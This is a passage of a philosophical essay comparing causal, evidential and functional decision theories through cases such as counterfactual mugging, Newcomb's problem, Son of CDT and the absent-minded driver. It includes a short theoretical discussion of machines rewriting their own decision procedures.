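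Replying to Schmied, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly proposed that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm, and that Newcomb's problem shows the two can conflict. He thinks it would be naive to assume that the best algorithm always produces the best act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that does less good than another. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that an agent who follows FDT doesn't compare algorithms, because her algorithm is fixed and she is working out what its output will be. If he is right, FDT and CDT give competing answers to the question of what she should do now.

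Schwarz would get the benefits by changing what the agent wants. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, she can refuse a blackmailer and still be rational by CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. People who care about each other will also cooperate in situations where selfish people would not. Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced people like this, and if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but she would rarely face it.

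This is sensible advice for anyone raising children or building agents, and someone who knows that her later self will have such desires can trust that self without a commitment device. But it doesn't help the traveller, who by stipulation cares only about her life and her money.

Justin Fisher wanted to count the act itself as rational. In his *disposition-based decision theory*, what an agent should do depends on which disposition would have been best at a "critical point", the latest time before the choice when her dispositions could naturally have been shaped. In counterfactual mugging, that point comes before the coin toss. In reply to Schmied, a reader defended Fisher by imagining an ideal agent who knows only what the real agent knew at that point. The ideal agent would adopt a disposition to pay, so the real one should pay even if she had never thought about such a game. Schwarz complains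 that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to mention Fisher, although FDT closely resembles his theory and an earlier one by Gauthier.

Yudkowsky had in fact discussed Fisher's theory years before, and he thought it had much in common with precommitment. It doesn't bring the agent's earlier and later viewpoints into agreement, he objected, but only picks one of them to be in control. It is also unclear why we should stop at dispositions to act, when we could ask which disposition to choose dispositions would have been best. And if we use CDT to find the best disposition, the critical point may come too late. A predictor might have worked everything out from the state of the universe a billion years ago, and then no disposition the agent acquired could have any effect on the prediction. (A commenter replied that Fisher puts the critical point before the first event in the story, but an agent can hardly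 acquire a disposition before she exists.)

The computer scientist Gary Drescher made a simpler objection. Suppose the agent has cultivated a disposition to pay that still leaves her free to choose. When the mugger asks for his $10, she needs a reason to act on that disposition, and it is hard to see why having cultivated it should be one. Someone replied that a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, so if she refuses, she never had it. This is true, but it doesn't help the earlier self decide whether she needs to bind her later self. A disposition that works whatever the later self thinks about paying is another form of binding, while one that works through her judgement requires something to persuade her that paying is correct.

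Fisher's theory follows a common pattern of argument that Andreou describes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some philosophers first distinguish evaluating actions from evaluating ways of deliberating, and then argue that it is rational to act as a beneficial way of deliberating requires. Everyone can agree that the disposition was beneficial, but Drescher objects to the second step.

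### Loyalty to an earlier self

Schmied accepts, for the sake of argument, that the later self has no such reason by the standards of decision theory. He starts from a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to precommit to refusing him. We can't foresee every situation like this, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He calls this the "great commitment" and leaves the question of exactly what it covers to what he calls *commitment theory*, which he thinks already includes much of the technical work on updatelessness.

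If following the policy is only the result of a rational commitment, decision theory would tell us which choices are rational, and commitment theory would tell us how to force our later selves to be irrational. Schmied imagines a traveller who made the great commitment before she went into the desert. At the cash machine, she thinks that paying is obviously irrational, but she can't bring herself to leave without paying. In the bomb case, his character weeps and reaches for the safe box, but finds that he can't betray his past self and takes the box with the bomb.

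The character is easier to understand than someone who calmly calculates that burning to death is optimal, and Schmied thinks it at least conceivable that a real person would act as the character does. It is doubtful that many people could. One of Schmied's readers would pay a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted it, but would not burn to death for him. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary agent who makes the commitment today has no reason to extend it to what she has already learned. Yudkowsky similarly objected that a causal decision theorist who makes such a commitment does not become a follower of FDT. Schmied replied that this makes little difference to people, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough to tell the two apart.

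Schmied thinks the framing ultimately fails, because decision theorists can't avoid metaphysical questions, such as whether possible worlds in which things went differently are in some sense real. He also thinks the LessWrong theories are closer to the truth.

Wei Dai thought commitment theory conceded too much. He cared more about what "rational" means than about making particular recommendations easier to accept, partly because he had little idea what those recommendations would be in practice. He was also confused about the meaning of the word, but he considered the concept central to any account of what people should do. He argued that there may be a more elegant account of rationality, on which people should always do what is rational. Until someone ruled that out, he did not want to say that we should force our future selves to be irrational.

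Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decision theory and one for commitment theory. Dai asked whether this was true or just easier to get people to accept. He worried that a compromise made to win people over would be hard to take back and would leave them with a confused concept.

Dai and Schmied would both have the traveller pay, but whether paying is rational affects what her earlier self can expect. If it is rational, she can count on any later self who reasons well to pay, including one who has forgotten her commitment or never made it. If it is an irrational act of loyalty, she can count on it only if she did become loyal and her loyalty is strong enough. It may well be strong enough when $1,000 is at stake, but Schmied's own readers suggest that such loyalty would often fail in front of the bomb.

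### "She will see that it is rational"

DiGiovanni considers someone who is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and plans to take one box. She is confident that she will, because she thinks her later self will recognise that this is the rational thing to do. DiGiovanni replies that rationality is supposed to be about winning, and that once her later self can see the million, she wins by taking both boxes, whereas her earlier self wins if the predictor expects her to take one. He sees no independent reason to measure winning from any point of view but that of the person choosing.

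She might answer that her later self is choosing a policy for such situations, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only under a prior that leaves the contents of the boxes uncertain, and her later self knows what they contain. Judging her choice by that prior assumes that she ought to be updateless, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

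DiGiovanni accepts that people carry out plans they would rather drop, but he thinks other motives usually help them do it. Someone who has dragged herself to the gym would feel foolish going home without exercising, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty telling it. He finds it hard to imagine summoning such feelings to make himself leave money in an open box. In his view, people who really can bind themselves by forming an intention should do so, and they don't need updateless decision theory to explain why. But he worries that people overestimate this ability and give things up for commitments they never actually made.

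The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the opposite view. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Carlsmith imagines that while in the desert he could rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay the driver. He would want to rig it, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city?"

DiGiovanni answers by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. Carlsmith's question sounds to DiGiovanni like asking why she doesn't just burn it. This is because DiGiovanni holds the time-slice view that a later self is no more bound by an earlier self's plans than another person would be.

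The mother's refusal seems reasonable, but the driver never predicted what she would do. Suppose he had rescued her son only because he foresaw that she would burn the money. A follower of FDT would then think she should burn it, for the same reason that the traveller should pay. DiGiovanni would presumably still disagree. His comparison therefore shows how the case looks to someone who holds the time-slice view, but gives others little reason to adopt that view.

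Carlsmith's question has a similar weakness. With the bomb attached, a traveller who accepts causal decision theory has reason enough to pay, because paying saves her arm. Without the bomb, she will think she can "just pay" only if she already believes there is another reason to pay. The question does show how odd her position is, since she would risk an arm to guarantee an act that she could perform without that risk.

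### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to settle the dispute by looking at results, because people who follow FDT tend to end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we compare them. If two people are already being blackmailed for $1, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses. If we also count how often each is blackmailed, the one who refuses may do better over a lifetime. But even that depends on the world they live in. If someone punished followers of FDT by offering them worse options than everyone else, it would be better to follow almost any other theory.

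A commenter objected that no theory can protect people from being punished for following it, so such a world shouldn't count against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. But a causal decision theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which she can't control. MacAskill similarly objects that causal and evidential decision theorists each think their own theory gets the most expected utility, but disagree about how to calculate it.

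Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish people who follow CDT. He would rather test a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face those problems. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, or show from neutral premises that refusing the blackmailer is insane.

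In another of Schwarz's cases, the policy requires a choice that no earlier self could have wanted. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", his father might well have had no children, and the man would rather exist miserably than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, which will make his life much worse than that of a CDT follower. A commenter replied that the story becomes contradictory if every ancestor reasoned this way with certainty, but Schwarz had assumed only a significant probability that the man would not have existed.

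Binding can't explain why the man should do this, because he had no earlier self who could have bound him before his father decided. DiGiovanni makes the same point about updatelessness in general. An earlier self may reasonably talk herself into being updateless for the sake of the benefits, but nobody made commitments before knowing whether she would exist. A defender of FDT has to say that the man's reason never depended on an earlier self.

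DiGiovanni accuses the updateless side of assuming its conclusion, and Meacham made the same charge against the critics of his cohesive rule. Both charges are correct. One side starts from the principle that an agent should do what is best given what she knows now, and the other from the principle that she should do what the best policy prescribes. Each principle seems obvious to people who accept it and question-begging to everyone else. Meacham proposed choosing between rules by how well their recommendations match our intuitions about cases.

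By that standard, updateless theories do well with the hitchhiker and badly with the bomb. Many people would want the traveller to pay the driver and the agent to take the safe box, and Gauthier's test gives both answers. Even after paying, the traveller is better off than she would have been without her policy, while an agent who burns to death is not. But a good predictor will foresee that someone who follows Gauthier's test would take the safe box if she saw a bomb. He will therefore put the bomb in the other box, and she will have to pay him $100 that a follower of FDT would almost certainly have kept.

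## What the wish to change one's decision procedure shows

If neither side can persuade the other to accept its principle, we can try judging each theory by its own standard. Suppose a person could swap her way of making decisions for any other. If she would give up the theory she now follows, something seems to be wrong with it, and we can see this without relying on intuitions about bomb cases.

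Yudkowsky's test of reflective consistency works like this. A procedure fails if someone who uses it wishes that she had a different one. He doesn't count every such wish against a procedure, however. The problem that prompts it must be time-invariant. Otherwise she may want to change only because early decisions pay better. The toxin puzzle, as Kavka described it, doesn't meet this condition. Someone who intends at midnight to drink the toxin, and then drinks it, gets a million dollars and a day's illness. Someone who decides to drink it only in the afternoon just gets ill. If the woman wishes that she formed intentions more easily, a defender of her present procedure can blame the billionaire's terms. (This excuse would not work if the scanner predicted what she would do in the afternoon, rather than reading what she intended at midnight.)

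The problem must also be fair, which is harder to define.

### Which problems are fair?

A puzzle called the Alphabetical Box shows why Yudkowsky needs this restriction. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online encyclopedia he helped set up, describes a version based on Newcomb's problem. A being called Upsilon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent chooses between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by picking whichever comes first alphabetically. An agent who takes one box for any other reason finds it empty. Anyone who knew that Upsilon would examine her tomorrow would want to start choosing alphabetically today, whether she followed CDT, EDT or FDT, so an unrestricted test would reject all three.

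Unlike Upsilon, who cares why the agent takes one box, Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, even if she chooses by alphabetical order. Yudkowsky therefore counts a problem as fair if the results depend only on what decisions the agent makes or would make, not on how she reaches them. Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging are all fair by this definition.

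Causal decision theorists can reply with a narrower definition of fairness, on which a comparison between two people is fair only if their results depend on nothing but their physical acts. Arbital quotes a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce in which Rachel has taken the $1,000 and Irene, who refused it, is rich. When Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her, Rachel admits that she does, but says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene could have had $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, while Rachel could have had $1,000 or nothing. Arbital adds that when results depend only on physical acts, followers of CDT always end up as rich as anyone else.

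Neither definition names a theory, but each suits the people who propose it. Arbital gives a counterexample to the idea that Yudkowsky's definition covers every problem Joyce's does and more, which might have seemed a reason to prefer it. A $20 bill is lying in the street, and two days ago a perfect predictor would have bombed an orphanage if he had foreseen that FDT, in particular, would lead its followers to pick the bill up. He doesn't mind what followers of CDT do. A follower of CDT takes the $20 and thinks that a follower of FDT could have taken it just as safely, since picking up a bill today can't cause a bombing two days ago. She therefore considers the problem fair, while a follower of FDT thinks the predictor has singled out followers of FDT.

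Arbital's better argument for the wider definition is that people often can't escape the problems it covers. A causal decision theorist might say that an ideal traveller would control her face in the desert, so that what the driver sees would depend on an act she could choose. But most of us don't have that much control. What we would do in the city affects how we look when we promise to pay, and a useful decision theory should handle that. This is a good reason to want a theory that does well in such cases, but Rachel can agree that she would like to do well in them and still deny that she chose wrongly among the options she had. Whether the problem is fair to her depends on whether we should judge her by her present options or by her policy, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

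### Rules that recommend themselves

Academic philosophers have a similar test, which goes back to Brian Skyrms's 1982 point that choosing a rule for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so we can apply any decision rule to it. A rule is *self-recommending* if it ranks itself among the best rules to adopt. Meacham defines this precisely using the comprehensive strategies that his own rule ranks. Given an agent's beliefs and utilities, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it scores highest.

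Meacham also restricts the test, but by limiting which agents it covers rather than by asking whether problems are fair. He considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same utilities and almost always follow the rule. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads and knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. By her present beliefs, always betting on heads is better than doing whatever EDT will recommend later. This doesn't count against EDT, because the difference is due to her memory loss. Nor would it count against EDT if she preferred another rule because she now cares about everyone's happiness but expects to care only about money in future. The test therefore excludes Ulysses, because the sirens change what he wants, but it includes Parfit's hitchhiker.

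Even with these restrictions, both standard theories fail. EDT fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where its followers usually get only $1,000. Someone whose rule was to take only the one box, whatever she saw, would usually get $1,000,000, so EDT scores that rule higher than itself. CDT fails in Satan's apple because it scores the rule "take the first 100 pieces, then stop" higher than CDT itself, which gets Eve expelled.

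A causal decision theorist can't complain that Satan is unfair. He makes everyone the same offers and expels anyone who takes infinitely many pieces, whatever her reasons, so Eve's result depends only on her physical acts. The apple is thus an exception to Arbital's claim that followers of CDT do as well as anyone on such problems. (She can still blame Eve's inability to bind herself, if she accepts the Binding Principle that Meacham rejects.)

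Meacham takes these failures as some reason to look for another rule. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, goes further and argues that a theory that rules out its own use (a *self-undermining* theory) cannot be correct. If such a theory were correct, it would be right about which options are rational, including the option of using it, so it would be irrational to use a theory that is always right. Pettigrew thinks this is absurd, at least for the ideal agent he assumes, who can apply the theory without error. An ordinary person might do better to avoid a correct theory that was too complicated for her.

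His argument is convincing if a theory affects someone's life only through the options she picks by using it. This is true of the decisions he considers, in which the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, but not of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has already rewarded or penalised her for what he thinks she will pick. A causal decision theorist can treat this as a further drawback of using CDT, much like that of using a theory that is too complicated, and CDT may still be right about every act.

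A bad rule can also pass the test easily. Pettigrew's simplest example is a rule that permits everything. A more interesting one is Maximin, which requires an agent to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose she can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or a bet that gives her 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Under Maximin, she takes the 1. She is then offered another 1 for certain, or a bet that gives her 3 if it doesn't rain, and she takes the 1 again. She ends up with 2, although the two bets together would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

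Yet Maximin recommends itself if the agent doesn't know which decision she will face. She might face one in which every option pays nothing, so all rules have the same worst outcome, and Maximin ranks itself level with the rest. Choosing alphabetically also recommends itself. As Arbital points out, "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory" in the alphabet, so anyone who chooses alphabetically will choose to go on doing so.

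Whether a theory undermines itself can also depend on what counts as using it. Pettigrew's draft concluded that nearly all the rules for people whose beliefs don't settle on a single probability are self-undermining. The published version, in *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025), concludes that popular rules of this kind never straightforwardly undermine themselves. They often leave several options open but rule out certain ways of picking among them, such as picking at random. Theories that allow for a person's attitude to risk still undermine themselves, given some beliefs about what decisions lie ahead.

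### Keeping every plan and still wanting to change

An agent can want to replace her decision procedure without being someone who breaks her plans. Arbital does describe a follower of CDT who works against herself. Before Newcomb's predictor arrives, she pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes the $1,000. After the predictor has left, she unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and takes it. A sophisticated chooser would try to foresee this and hire someone she couldn't send away. If she couldn't find anyone suitable, she would keep her $100 and plan to take both boxes.

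In a LessWrong discussion of counterfactual mugging, Sylvester Kollin disputed another writer's claim that CDT and EDT are dynamically unstable. The other writer's reason was that their followers want to commit to paying the mugger but don't pay if they haven't committed. Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser wouldn't pay either, yet she is dynamically consistent. She predicts that she would refuse, so she never makes a plan to pay that she would later break.

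Dai replied that she seems to lack something else, which he called self-endorsement. If she could adopt any decision theory before hearing how the coin had landed, she would pick one that would make her pay, because paying is the better policy before the toss. She would therefore change her decision theory even though she keeps all her plans.

Kollin recognised this as a question about self-recommendation. He agreed that sophisticated choice might be self-undermining, but thought the answer could depend on how one interprets the theory. If rewriting oneself counts as one more act available to a sophisticated chooser, she does what the theory requires when she rewrites herself, but she no longer follows it by the time she meets the mugger.

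The writer whom Kollin had corrected explained that a theory is stable, in this sense, if its followers have no use for commitments. Kollin thought this sounded question-begging and asked whether such instability is a problem at all. A sophisticated chooser would say that it isn't. She needs commitments as she needs an umbrella, because of what she expects to happen and not because her thinking is flawed. Her opponent will answer that she is protecting herself against her own considered judgement, not against something external like rain.

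### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

If a follower of CDT could rewrite her decision procedure, CDT would give her reason to adopt something other than FDT. This dispute would matter less if she would become a follower of FDT, since we could then start with either theory and end up with FDT.

Suppose an agent gains the power to rewrite her decision procedure at 7 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's two boxes at 9. The predictor is right 99% of the time and takes into account any rewriting she will do.

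If the predictor is going to examine the agent at 8, what she does to herself at 7 will affect what he finds. Making herself take one box is worth $990,000 and letting herself take both is worth $11,000, so she makes herself take one.

If he examined her at 6, he has already worked out how she will rewrite herself at 7 and what she will do at 9. His prediction is just as reliable as before, but nothing she does at 7 can affect it. She therefore calculates that making herself take both boxes is worth $1,000 more than making herself take one. She makes sure she will take both, and at 9 she nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

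| What she usually gets | Examined at 6 a.m. | Examined at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| She follows CDT throughout | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She follows CDT and rewrites herself at 7 a.m. | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She follows FDT throughout | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The procedure in the middle row is usually called Son of CDT, as in Arbital's article *Son of CDT*. Someone who follows it treats 7 a.m. as special for the rest of her life. She would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of herself made after 7 but defect against a copy made before 7, even if the earlier copy also rewrote itself at 7 and now reasons exactly as she does.

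One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted this. He argued that at 7 a.m. she is choosing a procedure rather than a number of boxes, so she has no reason to write in an exception for early predictions. Yudkowsky replied that, by her own reckoning, the exception gains her $1,000 and has no effect on whether the box is full. If she left it out because the predictor would have foreseen it, she would already be reasoning as TDT requires.

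The reader suggested that they had different kinds of self-modification in mind. He had assumed that the old procedure would not control the new one's individual decisions. If she can only keep CDT or adopt FDT whole, and she expects most predictors to examine her later, she will adopt FDT and take one box even against the predictor who came at 6. The gap appears only if she can tailor her new procedure closely enough to exclude him. People can seldom change themselves that precisely, so someone who tried to become a one-boxer might end up taking one box against him too.

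A machine might have finer control over its decision procedure, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which such a machine could lose money. A wealthy machine trades on the stock market, and a researcher threatens it with a virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the machine pays him $100 million. The researcher can predict perfectly what a machine will do if he has its program, and he releases the virus only if he is confident of being paid. After the release, a machine that follows CDT pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If it could rewrite itself before he got its program, it would make itself refuse, and he would not release the virus.

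In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the blackmailer already has the machine's original program, but the machine can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He has to allow for this when he predicts whether it will pay. The machine would do best to make itself refuse. Because its original program would lead it to do this, he would foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

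Under CDT, however, the machine treats that program as separate from itself and unaffected by its own rewriting. If he predicts from the program that the machine will refuse, there will be no virus whatever the machine does now. If he predicts that it will pay, he will release the virus, and the machine will be better off if it can pay. The machine therefore doesn't rewrite itself. He foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the machine is certain he has predicted that it will pay, it would even spend $49 million to prevent anyone from making it refuse, since being able to pay saves it $50 million.

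Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we can't count on a machine that starts with CDT to correct how it decides, and they think EDT has similar trouble. Choosing whole policies isn't enough to fix this. A version of CDT that picks the best policy before observing anything would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it too treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what the machine decides. To refuse, the machine must also treat the prediction as depending on its decision, as it would under FDT.

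An agent cannot rewrite her decision procedure early enough to influence Meacham's predictor, who acted before she was born. If this is the only predictor a follower of CDT will ever meet, she doesn't want a different procedure, since by her standards no change she could make would put the million in the box. CDT therefore passes the test of reflective consistency in this case, though she will probably leave with only $1,000.

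Son of CDT seems to pass the test more generally. As Arbital notes, any further successors would treat the same moment as special, so someone who follows it has no reason to rewrite herself again. But she still takes both boxes against the 6 a.m. predictor, and a machine like her still pays in Retro Blackmail. An advocate of FDT who thinks these are mistakes needs an argument besides reflective consistency.

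A critic of Son of CDT, the procedure a CDT agent would rewrite herself to follow, might object that it makes later choices depend oddly on when the rewrite happened. Suppose two women who start with CDT face Newcomb's problem. One rewrites herself at 7 a.m. and the other at 8:30, and the predictor examines them both at 8. At 9 a.m. the first takes one box and the second takes both, although neither can now affect what the predictor put in them. The first should take both boxes if what matters is the best act given what they know now, and the second should take one if what matters is the best policy. It makes sense to build Son of CDT at 7 a.m., but neither principle supports it as an account of how to choose at 9.

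### Can a theory rightly recommend its own replacement?

A causal decision theorist can accept all this and deny, as Burgess and Joyce do, that it counts against CDT. Nobody faults the reasoning that led Parfit's man to take his drug. If a follower of CDT wishes she followed another theory, this shows that following CDT makes her worse off in the world she expects to live in, but not that she should leave the $1,000 behind once the predictor has gone.

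Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended a similar position against Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies how agents choose successors as their computing power grows. Garrabrant found successors such as Son of CDT unsatisfying because it is hard to work out what they will do, and because anyone with a good reason to like one could presumably describe it directly, without referring to the theory that would produce it. Christiano replied that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't trust its decisions, we are in trouble anyway. He saw no more need to predict the successor's behaviour than to predict every other decision the agent will make.

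This answers the worry that wanting to be replaced is a bad sign in itself, because choosing to be replaced may be one of the agent's better decisions. But someone who thinks the agent should take one box against the 6 a.m. predictor has no reason to trust what a follower of CDT does at 7. The successor will take both boxes because its maker thought that was correct, so on this view it has inherited its maker's mistake. Anyone who accepts CDT will see no mistake. Christiano's argument shows that we can trust the successor as far as we trusted the original, and people already disagreed about how far to trust the original.

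Arbital also argues from simplicity. Under CDT, we have to study both which decisions are rational and which complicated procedure a rational person would force her future self to follow. *Logical decision theory*, Arbital's name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, has a single principle for both. Arbital compares CDT to a theory of belief that tells people to always follow the evidence, except that they should believe everything Fred from accounting says. It is as fair to ask what is special about 7 a.m. as it is to ask what is special about Fred.

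This argument has some force, but Arbital admits that choosing alphabetically is also simple and coherent. These qualities can support a theory only if it also gives believable answers, and people who would take the safe box in the bomb case think FDT does not.

Rewriting oneself also doesn't fit neatly under either binding or trust. The woman whom the predictor examined at 8 a.m. is still free to take both boxes at 9, but she takes one because, by her new standards, that is right. Her earlier self could rely on this judgement without removing any of her options, but only because she had just replaced her old judgement with one she liked better. A woman who has always followed FDT can trust her later self without changing her decision procedure, even if the predictor examined her at 6. A causal decision theorist will agree that this trust is well placed, but will add that she is trusting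 herself to give up $1,000 for no gain.

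## When the later self cannot be bound: forgetting and the absent-minded driver

A person who has rewritten her decision procedure will still have the new one tomorrow, even if she forgets rewriting it. But a promise or resolution can guide her only if she remembers it. If she has forgotten her plan and no device forces her to follow it, she will do what she planned only if she reasons her way to the same answer again, so her earlier self has to rely on her reasoning.

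The best-known forgetful planner is the absent-minded driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). He sits in a bar, planning his way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He has no notebook or other device to keep track. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, nobody is predicting him, and his two choices are linked only by his bad memory.

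Piccione and Rubinstein's driver remembers the plan he made in the bar. But if he would reject that plan after thinking it through at an exit, a driver who had forgotten it could not recover it by reasoning there.

### The plan in the bar and the view from the road

He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he won't know which is which. If he has to do the same thing for certain at every exit, his best plan is never to leave the highway, which is worth 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance each time. If he continues with probability *p* at any exit he comes to, his plan is worth

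V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit has an expected payoff of 1.25. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit and wonders which one it is. On this plan he reaches the first exit every night and the second on two nights out of three, so three in every five exits he reaches are first exits. It seems reasonable for him to have a credence (degree of confidence) of 3/5 that this is the first.

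Suppose he thinks he can reset *p* for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. With credence α in being at the first exit, he expects

R(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The slope of R is 7α − 3 − 6αp, which is zero at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). If α is 3/5, this is 1.2/3.6 = 1/3. On the road, he calculates that keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he wants to switch. His goals haven't changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

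If he acts on this reasoning whenever he can, he will switch at the first exit every night, and his plan will be worth V(1/3) = 1. The change that seemed to gain him 0.2 lowers his average payoff by 1/3 a night.

The driver's calculation counts some journeys twice. A night on which he reaches both exits gets double weight in his credence, because it includes two exits where he might now be. That weighting is reasonable for working out where he is. But he also assumes that one choice controls both exits, so he counts the whole result of that night once for each exit.

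He could instead look for a plan he wouldn't want to reset once on the road. The only such plan is to continue with probability 4/9. His credence in being at the first exit would then be 9/13, and the formula for the best *p* gives 4/9 again. Judged from the bar, however, this plan is worth only about 1.19, less than tossing a coin.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a test of the driver's reasoning that resembles reflective consistency. A program computes what he should do at each exit, then lets him either carry out its answer or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability. If its answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he has always accepted its answer before, he will sometimes expect to gain by replacing it, for example when the alternative is 1/3, as we have seen.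 Only if the program's answer is 4/9 would he never expect to gain by replacing it on the road. But if he had the choice in the bar, before setting out, he would replace that program with one that answers 2/3.

### Choosing only at this exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. According to the passages that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, they think the driver can determine only what he does at the exit in front of him. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognising that he uses the same reasoning at both. He thus treats himself at the other exit much as time-slice rationality tells him to, like another person with the same aims.

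Let *q* be the probability that he continues at the other exit. His credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + q), and in being at the second q/(1 + q). His two options are then worth:

Exit now: 4q/(1 + q)

Continue now: [4(1 − q) + q + q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)

Continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If *q* is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. Neither answer fits the assumption that he behaves the same way at both exits. Only *q* = 2/3 does, because exiting and continuing are then worth 8/5 each.

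So the plan from the bar survives, but only because he is indifferent. If he is confident that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he will do equally well here by exiting for certain, continuing for certain or using any odds in between. The LessWrong entry *absentminded driver* asks how a driver in this position ends up choosing 2/3. If he took his indifference as permission to exit, he would take the first exit every night and end up in the disastrous area. His calculation gives him no reason not to, because it treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed.

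A driver who remembers his plan hardly needs resolve to follow it, because by his own calculation at the exit he would do no better by deviating. A driver who has forgotten it has a harder problem, because he also needs grounds for expecting 2/3 at the other exit. He could get them by working out the best plan again, but then he would already know what to do, and the calculation about this one exit would add nothing.

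In a 2009 LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai recommended that the driver remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out, and asked why Aumann and colleagues had not simply let him do so. An updateless driver does this by treating himself as a program that receives a random number at each exit. He works out that he does best if he exits for a third of the possible numbers, and he never needs to estimate where he is. Dai saw this as a drawback as well as a convenience, because the probability of being at the first exit seems like it should matter.

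Recomputing also works if the driver has no coin or other way to randomize. He then continues at every exit, which is worth 1. Under the approach of Aumann and colleagues, he has reason to abandon any plan. If he expects to continue at the other exit, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to exit there, he must be at the first exit now, and continuing is worth 4. Aumann and colleagues apparently thought this case not very interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox is strongest here, because a definition of rational choice shouldn't depend on having a coin.

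Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that the driver must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. They ask why he should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues and argued that we should model the driver as two separate agents, with chance deciding which of them reaches the first exit. But in this game one agent can always exit while the other always continues, and neither will want to change. Their expected payoff is 2, because the agent who exits is equally likely to come first or second. No single driver could achieve this, since he would have to behave differently at two exits he can't tell apart.

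Still, Piccione and Rubinstein have no doubt that the driver should commit to 2/3 if he can. They are unsure only about how he should reason at an exit, and they don't think either way of reasoning is always right.

### When reasoning on the spot recovers the best plan

The slope of V at q is 4 − 6q. The driver's gain from continuing is this slope divided by 1 + q, the average number of exits he reaches in a night. So if a slightly higher chance of continuing would improve the plan as judged from the bar, continuing will also look better than exiting when he is at an exit.

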